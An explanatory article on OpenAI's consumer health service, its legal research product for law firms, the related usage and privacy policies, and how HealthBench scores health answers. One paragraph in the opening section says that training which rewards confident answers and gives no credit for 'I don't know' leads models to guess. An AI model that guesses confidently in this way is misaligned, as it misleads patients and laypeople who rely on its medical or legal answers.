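# ChatGPT Health, Astra for Law and consumer AI advice in medicine and law: safety, accuracy and liability

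## What OpenAI offers for health and for law, and who uses it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, runs two services in health and law, fields where much of the work legally requires a license. Health in ChatGPT, launched in January 2026 as ChatGPT Health, lets members of the public connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask about them. Astra for Law, launched in September 2026, is a legal research and drafting tool that OpenAI sells to law firms and to companies that make legal software. Ordinary ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI does not sell for one regulated task, but hundreds of millions of people ask it about their health every week, and people without a lawyer ask it about their legal problems.

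### How a language model produces an answer

All of these products run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further on sample conversations and graded answers, which makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Many newer models also use this process to produce lengthy intermediate reasoning before the reply.

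That procedure does not check statements against the world. A model can reproduce a lot of accurate medicine and law because its training text contained a lot of both, but where that text was thin, the most likely-looking words may be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The best-known kind is a citation to a court case that does not exist. Legal citations have a fixed form (two parties, a volume, a page, a year), which a model can fill in fluently even if no judge ever decided such a case. A model can get a drug dose wrong in the same way, and the error is harder for a layperson to catch because a wrong number looks just like a right one. Training can add to the problem if graders reward confident answers and give no credit for "I don't know," because a model then scores better by guessing.

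The usual remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents, such as web pages, court opinions or a patient's own lab results, and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval supplies facts that the model's training data could not have included, such as last week's blood test, and gives the reader something to check the answer against. Errors can still occur because the search can miss the right document, the model can misreport a document it has, or the document can be out of date. OpenAI warns its health users about outdated records, since a patient's medication list may include drugs the patient has stopped taking.

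Advice can be bad without any hallucination. Telling someone with a medical emergency to see a doctor next week may involve no false statement about medicine, but it is an error in triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care.

### From ChatGPT Health to Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, as a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory and files. Users could connect medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. Access began with "a small group of early users" and a waitlist (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). People on OpenAI's consumer plans could apply unless they lived in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and the connection to medical records worked only in the United States.

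The company had been preparing for about two years, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, a report for Fortune. At the press preview Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, described her own hospital stay with a kidney stone and an infection. A resident had prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against the medical history she kept in ChatGPT, which flagged that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. The resident was relieved, Simo said, and explained that she had only a few minutes for each patient. This is one anecdote from an executive launching a product, but it fairly illustrates the use OpenAI has in mind, where the patient has the whole record to hand when the doctor has no time to read it. Simo also had a doctor at the bedside who could judge whether the warning was right, which someone asking the same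 question at home at night would not have.

OpenAI had expected to open the service to everyone within weeks. The general release came on July 23, more than six months later, and in a different form. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with early access had taken place outside the dedicated space, so it gave up the separation. Users who connect records can now draw on them in any ChatGPT conversation, and by default ChatGPT asks permission first. The release covers logged-in users aged 18 and over in the United States on all four consumer plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro).

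A test of "ChatGPT Health" from early 2026 examined the small, walled-off product that had that name at the time, and the models have changed since. Models also differed by plan at the July launch, when free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health.

OpenAI also has products for medical professionals. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) names two, ChatGPT for Clinicians and OpenAI for Healthcare, which support medical staff with documentation, research and care delivery.

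### A legal product for lawyers

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, founder of the contract-software company Ironclad, to develop products for the legal sector. Among the things he found exciting in the legal industry, Boehmig listed state bars and pro bono organizations trying to close the "access to justice gap" between the people who need legal help and the people who can get it (LawNext, *Ironclad founder Jason Boehmig joins OpenAI*, 2026). Three months later, OpenAI launched a product for firms.

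OpenAI launched Astra for Law on September 17. It combines the existing GPT-6 Astra model with an index of American legal sources and a set of instructions for legal analysis (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). Only "selected" law firms could use it at first, through a program with protections for confidential client work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). Firms including Sullivan & Cromwell and Wachtell Lipton, which are among the most expensive in the country, had worked with OpenAI to develop and test legal applications. Among OpenAI's competitors, Google had expanded its offering for legal professionals the month before, Anthropic had been releasing tools for lawyers since January, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research database, had just launched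 a model trained on its legal content.

Some lawyers will use Astra for Law through products sold under other companies' names. OpenAI described it in *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) as a foundation that legal technology companies could build on, and named Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers, as customers that would do so.

Two months later, on November 17, OpenAI released an updated version and invited every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access (*Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026). ChatGPT Enterprise is the edition for organizations, so a company's in-house legal department can now apply as well as a law firm. Individuals, such as a tenant with an eviction notice, still can't apply.

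OpenAI offers its specialized health product to patients and its specialized legal product to lawyers. A lawyer who gets a wrong case from Astra for Law has the training to notice and a professional duty to check before the error reaches a client or a judge. A patient who gets a wrong reading of a lab result directly from the health product usually has no such training or duty. Physicians, hundreds of them by OpenAI's account, helped make the health product by writing test scenarios, grading sample answers and trying it before release, but no physician reviews the reply that a particular patient receives.

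Laypeople with legal questions use ordinary ChatGPT, which can search the web but lacks the legal index, and they have no professional to read the answers. A comparison reported by Riley gives a rough idea of the difference in accuracy between the two products. On 200 legal research questions, Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check 54% of the time, against 38.7% for the same model with web search alone. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort, so a lighter model on the free plan may well score below 38.7%.

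OpenAI's reasons for splitting its market this way are unclear. Licensing rules cannot fully explain the split, since both medicine and law have them. Law firms' budgets may be part of the reason.

### How many people ask

Nearly all the available usage figures describe ChatGPT as a whole. In January OpenAI said that over 230 million people worldwide ask health and wellness questions on ChatGPT each week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. In July it raised the figure to more than 300 million. Taken at face value, that is growth of about 30% in six and a half months.

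On June 18, only five weeks before the July launch, OpenAI was still using the figure of 230 million. The June post probably repeated the January count and the July post used a new one, though the number of people asking may instead have jumped in early summer. The wording also changed from "health and wellness" questions to "health-related" ones, and OpenAI did not explain in July how it had counted. The rise is probably real, but the figures are not a sound basis for calculating a monthly growth rate.

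A third figure, 40 million people a day, also counts people who ask health questions anywhere in ChatGPT. Some reports, including a press release from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, attribute it to ChatGPT Health. That cannot be right for early 2026, when the product was open only to a small group from a waitlist. The figure roughly fits the January count of 230 million people a week for all of ChatGPT. Forty million people a day makes 280 million daily visits a week, or a little over one day a week for each person.

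How many people have connected a medical record is another matter, and OpenAI gave no number for that in either launch post.

"Health question" is also a broad category. OpenAI's examples include insurance, workout routines and preparing for an appointment, so not all of the 300 million are looking for a diagnosis. But many of them write at length or come back often. In June OpenAI put its health traffic at billions of messages a week, or at least about nine per person.

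American consumers use ChatGPT for health information far more than any other AI tool. In a January 2026 survey described in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84% of those who used AI for health information used ChatGPT, and 49% used Google's Gemini, the next most popular tool.

### What OpenAI says the products are for

OpenAI has described its health service in nearly the same words since the start. In January it wrote that the service would "support, not replace, medical care" and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." In July it again promised "supporting, not replacing" the care people get from medical professionals. It cautioned that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and encouraged users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. It did not repeat the sentence about diagnosis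 and treatment. The omission may just be editing, but such statements matter because regulators decide whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended use, meaning what its maker says or shows it is for.

These descriptions are hard to reconcile with some of what OpenAI advertises. In the same July post, OpenAI praised GPT-5.5 Instant for getting better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. This is triage, which in a clinic is a job for a trained nurse or doctor. A person who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday and gets an answer has received something close to medical advice.

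From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using ChatGPT and its other products to give people "tailored advice that requires a license," with law and medicine as its examples, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still gave legal advice and would draft a contract on request, although some lawyers had mistaken the policy for a ban on such advice. OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaved, and Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

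Lawyers who studied the new wording thought it changed who would bear the blame. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, saw an overt effort to shift responsibility to the user, though it was uncertain whether this would succeed in court. Under the 2025 wording, someone who asked ChatGPT for advice on a divorce could arguably be breaking the rules, even though ChatGPT would still answer.

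OpenAI has since narrowed the clause. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, customers may not use its services for "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of a kind that requires a license, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." They also may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. Because the clause covers tools that "provide others" with advice, on a plain reading it now applies to a start-up that puts a chatbot lawyer on its website, but no longer to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease. OpenAI does not explicitly mention this revision in its changelog, although it refers there to clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses."

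Those requirements can still apply to an individual. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including law and medicine, without human review, and it counts "submissions" among those actions. A person may ask ChatGPT to draft a court filing, but letting an AI agent file it without human review would appear to break the policy. All of these rules bind the people and companies that use OpenAI's services and don't limit what ChatGPT itself may tell someone who asks.

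## How ChatGPT Health turns medical records into an answer

A typical question for Health in ChatGPT is whether a new cholesterol result is worse than the last one. A lot can go wrong before ChatGPT writes an answer, because it needs to know both results and which drugs the patient was taking at each test. It then has to judge whether the difference matters, since cholesterol readings vary by several percent from one test to the next without any change in health.

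### Connecting the records

The patient opens the Health tab in ChatGPT, finds her hospital or clinic, signs in to its patient portal and consents to the transfer. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, also lists Apple Health on an iPhone, Health Connect on an Android phone, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health as possible sources. OpenAI announced in January that it was working with b.well, whose network connects to American healthcare providers, for hospital records. The first sync takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history.

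Other technology companies have tried to gather patients' records in one place. Rajiv Leventhal, an analyst at Emarketer, argued in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* that efforts such as Apple's Health Records largely stalled because of fragmented access to records and worries about privacy. Access is still fragmented. ChatGPT can't connect to every provider, and an expired connection brings in no new results until the patient signs in again. If her previous cholesterol test was at a clinic she hasn't connected, ChatGPT has only the new result, or may compare it with a much older one.

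Imported records can be out of date. Suppose the patient stopped taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in the spring, but the hospital still lists it as current. A rise in her cholesterol would then look like a sign that the drug is failing, when it is the expected result of stopping it. During setup, ChatGPT takes her through her listed conditions and medications, and she can mark the statin as stopped. She can also correct the list later in conversation. These corrections change only her ChatGPT profile, so a doctor who opens her hospital chart will still see the statin listed as current.

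Data from watches and fitness apps is also incomplete. ChatGPT receives only what an app shares through Apple Health or Health Connect. Some proprietary scores are not shared, and OpenAI warns that others may differ from those in the original app.

### Permission and the choice of data

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked for permission by default, and the user could allow access once or always. On September 14, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT uses the data whenever it is relevant and asks first only for sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* attribute the change to the more than 70% of Health users who had already chosen to skip the prompts. A new user who prefers to be asked must now find the setting and change it.

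Next, the software has to retrieve the records that bear on the question. In its launch posts and help page, OpenAI says only that the software draws on "relevant" information. For the cholesterol question, the software might miss the earlier test, or retrieve total cholesterol for one date and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, for the other. It may also fail to consult the connected records at all, in which case OpenAI advises adding "@Health" to the message.

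ChatGPT could also use records that have nothing to do with the question. A mother who asks about her son's cholesterol in an ordinary chat could get an answer that factors in her own medical history. OpenAI designed the connected service for the user's own records and recommends a separate account or an isolated project for anyone else's.

Even complete records leave out much of what a doctor would ask about, such as a recent change of diet or a missed prescription. Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, encourages patients to use the product but wants to see their chats with it. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Dale explains that AI answers go wrong when patients omit context.

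### A test with ten years of Apple Watch data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected ChatGPT Health to an Apple Health account holding 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. Fowler asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave an F. It then called this a rough reading from device data alone and offered a more useful score if Fowler connected medical records. After Fowler connected them, the grade rose to a D.

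Fowler's doctor rejected the F grade from ChatGPT and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the AI wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" in Fowler's column, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

ChatGPT's main error was relying too heavily on weak measurements. It had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it based much of the bad grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. An Apple Watch only estimates VO2 max, which takes a treadmill and a mask to measure properly, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can run low, by 13% on average. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to drive the result. Fowler's recorded resting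 heart rate swung widely with each new watch, which suggests that the sensor had changed more than Fowler's heart had, but ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear health signal. For a closer look at the heart, Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that ChatGPT had not mentioned.

Fowler then asked the same question repeatedly, and the grade varied between F and B. Some answers overlooked Fowler's age, gender or recent vital signs, and some did not use blood tests that ChatGPT had access to.

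OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the large swings. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and said it was working to make answers more stable before opening the product to everyone. Apple said it had not worked directly with OpenAI on the product, had validated its fitness measures and keeps improving its heart-rate measurements.

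This was one man's data, and a letter grade for heart health has no agreed medical meaning, so nobody can say which grade was right. The swings are still a fault, because the same data should not produce both an F and a B. Anthropic's Claude, a rival chatbot, varied less on the same question, between a C and a B-minus. Comparing two cholesterol results is a much simpler task for the model. Fowler liked ChatGPT Health for narrow tasks like that, such as plotting the watch data or showing how activity levels changed after having children.

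The daughter of Amy Gleason, an adviser at the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a rare disease and was another early user who gave ChatGPT Health her records, but she had the opposite experience. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) called the two accounts "polar opposite" on accuracy. Both are anecdotes, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. Physicians tried the product with connected data before the July release, but OpenAI's launch post gave no results from their tests. Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, told Scientific American that there is little research on what happens when people treat a language model as a health authority.

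### What stays behind after the answer

After ChatGPT answers, OpenAI holds the patient's information in up to three forms. It keeps a synced copy of her records, which it deletes within 30 days after she disconnects the account. The conversation, which may include both cholesterol results, stays in her chat history until she deletes it. ChatGPT may also have saved a memory, a short note it uses to personalize later chats.

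OpenAI says it does not create memories directly from synced records. It does create them from conversations that use those records, so a diagnosis could end up in a memory if the patient discusses it. Disconnecting the hospital does not erase old chats, so a patient who wants everything gone also has to delete the chats and memories.

She can avoid leaving a memory by using a temporary chat, but by default it cannot access connected apps, including Health. Since late August, users have been able to start a "personalized" temporary chat, which can use connected apps without creating memories. They must choose this option at the start, and the chat becomes an ordinary one if they later save it.

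### The January promise and the July redesign

The original ChatGPT Health kept health information separate from other chats. OpenAI promised in January that health information and memories would "never flow back into your non-Health chats." ChatGPT could still use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, when answering a health question. If someone raised a health topic in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest switching to the protected Health space.

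OpenAI concluded that the separate space "added an unnecessary step" because 70% of health conversations took place outside it. It gave the example of a person with a food allergy who asks for a recipe and wants ChatGPT to know about the allergy without having to open a different part of the app. That is convenient, but the 70% figure measures only where people asked their questions, not why. Some may have stayed in ordinary chats out of habit, or because they did not want their medical records involved.

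| | January 7 | July 23 | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in the Health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Default permission | Automatic use inside Health, once connected | Prompt before use | No prompt for ordinary questions (new connections since September 14) |
| Memories from health chats | Stay inside Health | Can shape other chats | Can shape other chats |
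| Training on chats that use connected records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Allowed unless the user turns it off |

OpenAI left early users' old chats and files in a separate project instead of moving them into the new system. ChatGPT does not use that project's memories outside it. Other users can create an arrangement similar to the January one by setting up a project for health conversations and turning on project-only memory.

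In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting" a user had chosen. Less than four months later, it reversed part of that promise, as the last row of the table shows. Under its *Health Privacy Notice*, as updated on November 19, OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves. Depending on the user's settings, it may now train on conversations that refer to them and on "content derived from" them. OpenAI says it made the change to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant."

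OpenAI won't train on the lab report imported from the hospital, but it may train on the chat in which ChatGPT repeats and explains the numbers, unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone." Many people have probably never changed it. Most major chatbots are trained on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* indicates that people may also read some of these chats.

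The wording on advertising is narrower too. In July OpenAI said it would not use connected records, or conversations that used them, to target ads. In its November notice and help page, it makes that promise only for the synced records and does not mention the conversations.

### Why HIPAA does not apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US medical privacy law, protects medical records only when certain organizations hold them. Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy* that HIPAA binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that bill electronically, but not most consumer apps. The law also binds "business associates," the contractors that handle patient data for those organizations.

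A patient has a right to a copy of her medical record and may send it to an app of her choice. The app works for her, not the hospital, so it isn't the hospital's business associate. HIPAA still protects the hospital's original but doesn't protect the copy in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't sign business associate agreements for Health in ChatGPT, but it sells versions of ChatGPT to hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA can therefore protect a lab result when a doctor enters it but not when the patient enters the same result herself.

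The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Startup Fortune's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) therefore goes too far when it contrasts OpenAI with a hospital, which cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, and says OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint." The FTC has obtained orders against the prescription-discount service GoodRx and the online mental health companies BetterHelp and Cerebral. GoodRx had shared users' health information with advertising companies, including Facebook, after promising not to.

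The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, whose current version took effect in July 2024, also requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records drawing on several sources to tell users about breaches. The rule appears to cover Health in ChatGPT. A "breach" includes sharing data without the user's authorization as well as hacking. The rule would not stop OpenAI from using data in ways its users have agreed to.

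OpenAI acknowledges that some of what it collects may count as "consumer health data" under Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada. Both laws generally require a company to get consent before it collects or shares such data for purposes beyond the service the person asked for, and both give people the right to have it deleted. Washington's law also lets individuals sue. Patients in states without such laws depend more on OpenAI's own terms.

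### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

That dependence was the main complaint in The Record's January article *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, warned that OpenAI was bound only by "its own disclosures and promises" and could change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, worried about advertising. Because OpenAI was exploring ads as a business, he wanted an "airtight" separation between health data and what ChatGPT remembers from other conversations.

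OpenAI removed that separation in July and loosened its promise about training in November, so both warnings have proved largely correct. Neither change involved selling records, and OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data.

OpenAI answers such criticism by pointing to security and user choice. It encrypts all chats and further encrypts connected health data. Users decide which accounts to connect, can disconnect them at any time, and can turn off memory and model training. *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions*, from OpenAI's partner b.well, similarly argues that control depends on what users experience as well as on what the law requires, so users must understand what an app will access, how it will use the data and for how long. Encryption keeps outsiders away from the data but doesn't limit what OpenAI does with it, and choice protects people only if they notice when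 the terms change. Someone who connected her records in August, relying on the July promise, would have to learn of the November revision and then change a setting to keep what OpenAI first offered her.

Critics also ask what would happen if OpenAI changed hands. The Record recalled the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, whose customers were alarmed to learn that their genetic data was up for sale. OpenAI's notice allows it to disclose personal data "in connection with a business transaction" or to meet a legal obligation, which could include a subpoena for health chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Crawford asked in January whether OpenAI would tell users when the police request their health data, a pressing question for people seeking reproductive care that the November notice does not address.

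## How OpenAI grades its models' health answers

Health answers are hard to grade because most health questions have no single correct answer. OpenAI's main solution is HealthBench, a public test released in May 2025. Physicians decided in advance what a good answer to each of its questions should contain.

### From an answer to a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 simulated conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. Language models wrote many of them from situations physicians described, and others came from physicians trying to expose models' weaknesses. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The work took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026).

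For each conversation physicians wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Something a good answer should include carries positive points, and something it should avoid carries negative ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival Chinese test, puts the total at 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, does the grading. It reads the conversation and the answer and decides, for each criterion, whether the answer meets it. The score then compares the points earned with the maximum possible, as OpenAI explained in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025):

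$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative points}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

Suppose a parent asks what to give a child with a fever. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct dose of acetaminophen for the child's weight, 5 for listing warning signs that call for a doctor, and 5 for asking what other medicines the child has taken. It loses 8 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. An answer that gives the correct dose and the warning signs but suggests aspirin as an alternative gets 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 0.35.

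An answer that only lists the warning signs gets 5 out of 20, or 0.25. It is less useful than the answer with the aspirin but contains nothing dangerous, and it still scores lower. That ranking makes sense only if the 8-point penalty is large enough. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's weights, which physicians set without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another.

### What an average can hide

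OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations, and in recent publications it reports the result on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose a model recommends aspirin to the parent and meets none of the positive criteria, for a score of −8/20, or −0.4. If its other 99 answers each score 0.6, the dangerous answer lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.59, or one point on the 100-point scale. Slightly fuller answers in other conversations could make up that point.

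The HealthBench paper, by Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, includes a measure called worst-at-k that makes such failures easier to see. The model answers each question k times, and the researchers take the lowest score for each question and average those scores over all the questions. If a model scores 0.6 on 15 of 16 attempts at the fever question and −0.4 on the other, its average is about 0.54 but its worst-at-16 score is −0.4. A parent usually asks only once and can't tell which of the 16 answers they got.

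OpenAI publishes its newer results in system cards, the testing and safety documents that accompany its models. The HealthBench tables in the cards from July to September 2026 contain only averages. They do not include worst-at-k scores or an all-pass rate, which is the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric.

Average scores on HealthBench have nearly stopped rising. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57.7 after an adjustment for length, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 58.3. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. Above that ceiling, differences in score reflect flaws in the criteria and grading more than differences between answers. OpenAI now recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, and says that gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on other tests the company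 runs internally. Outsiders can't check that claim without the internal results.

### HealthBench Professional

The new test has a different audience. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases in which the model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Patients who use Health in ChatGPT ask different questions, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well the model answers them.

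The cases are also deliberately hard. About a third came from physicians looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the most difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). A score of 60 means that the model earned about 60% of the available points on these cases, not that 60% of its everyday answers are right.

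OpenAI also had physicians answer the cases, with unlimited time and internet access, and they scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. The product added about 11 points, a larger gain than many new models have brought.

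The later scores below come from the July card and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

| Who answered | Score, adjusted for length | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – | – |
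| GPT-5.6 Luna (August, for ChatGPT) | 44.1 | 46.8 | 2,920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August, for ChatGPT) | 54.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | 55.7 | 59.8 | 3,389 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July) | 57.7 | 62.4 | 3,618 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.8 | 61.2 | 2,119 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.8 | 59.5 | 1,573 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

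OpenAI followed these models with GPT-6.2, whose system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dates from November 17.

In July, every GPT-5.6 model outscored GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's health tests. But the versions that OpenAI put into ordinary ChatGPT in August scored lower, and the August Luna, for free users, scored well below GPT-5.5. Lower reasoning settings may partly explain the drop. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest settings, to match how most people use ChatGPT, and it may have done the same for the health tests. For free users, Luna was still an improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced.

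In June OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant's performance on the company's hardest health evaluations as "comparable to our frontier Thinking models," the slower models that reason before they reply. But the system cards show that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 13 points below GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. It also scored lower on the original HealthBench and on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because it was about a combined result from several evaluations and the settings may have differed, but it gave free users too favorable a picture.

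### Models against physicians

GPT-5.5 Instant did better in OpenAI's other comparison with physicians. The company asked physicians to respond to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. In 3,500 reviews, a separate panel of physicians compared these responses with those of several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context or ignored local conditions of care.

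Both results can be right, because the panel judged representative conversations, while HealthBench Professional contains mostly hard questions from clinicians. A model may write better replies than doctors do to common questions but worse replies to difficult cases.

Neither comparison measures doctors at their normal work. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order a test and ask more questions, while these physicians had to write a single reply to a written conversation. Doctors also tend to write briefly. The experts who wrote reference answers for *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for a typical model. If a rubric rewards completeness, a short answer can lose points for omitting things the expert knew but saw no reason to write down.

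### Points for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that a developer could use long answers to inflate scores without making the model safer or more useful, so it adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, the score for a 2,000-character answer is not adjusted, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points. GPT-6 Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so its score drops by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

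The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Among the eight models in the July card, GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score on the original HealthBench (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9). Its answers averaged more than 4,200 characters.

OpenAI set the penalties by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness and measuring how the scores changed. This method works less well for answers much shorter than those OpenAI measured. GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench are about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its adjusted score is 53.2, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.0. OpenAI attributes the drop to details that the shorter answers leave out. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed on, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 96.2. The lost points therefore probably came from details that physicians consider less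 essential, though one of those details could be important for a particular patient.

### How often graders and physicians agree

The physicians behind HealthBench often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 of them. Usually two physicians judged each answer against a given criterion, and the verdicts were split in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was more common for criteria on seeking more context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%), where a wrong answer can do great harm.

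Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. About 82% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations would make grades only somewhat more consistent, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

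The model grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. OpenAI also reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. This statistic averages how well the grader identifies the criteria physicians considered met and how well it identifies the unmet ones, and a perfect score is 1. It is a useful check because a grader that always answered "met" would match physicians on 77% of the criteria but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

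GPT-4.1 is therefore roughly as good a grader as one more physician. Its grades are adequate for comparing averages over thousands of answers, where random errors mostly cancel out, but they are a poor basis for judging a single answer. Averaging also doesn't remove any consistent bias in the grading.

Such a bias could favor OpenAI, which designed the tests, recruited the physicians, supplies the grader and publishes the results. But in OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, which used GPT-5.4 as the grader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 on HealthBench Professional, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. This is some evidence against crude favoritism. The tests are public, so other researchers can run them with a different grader.

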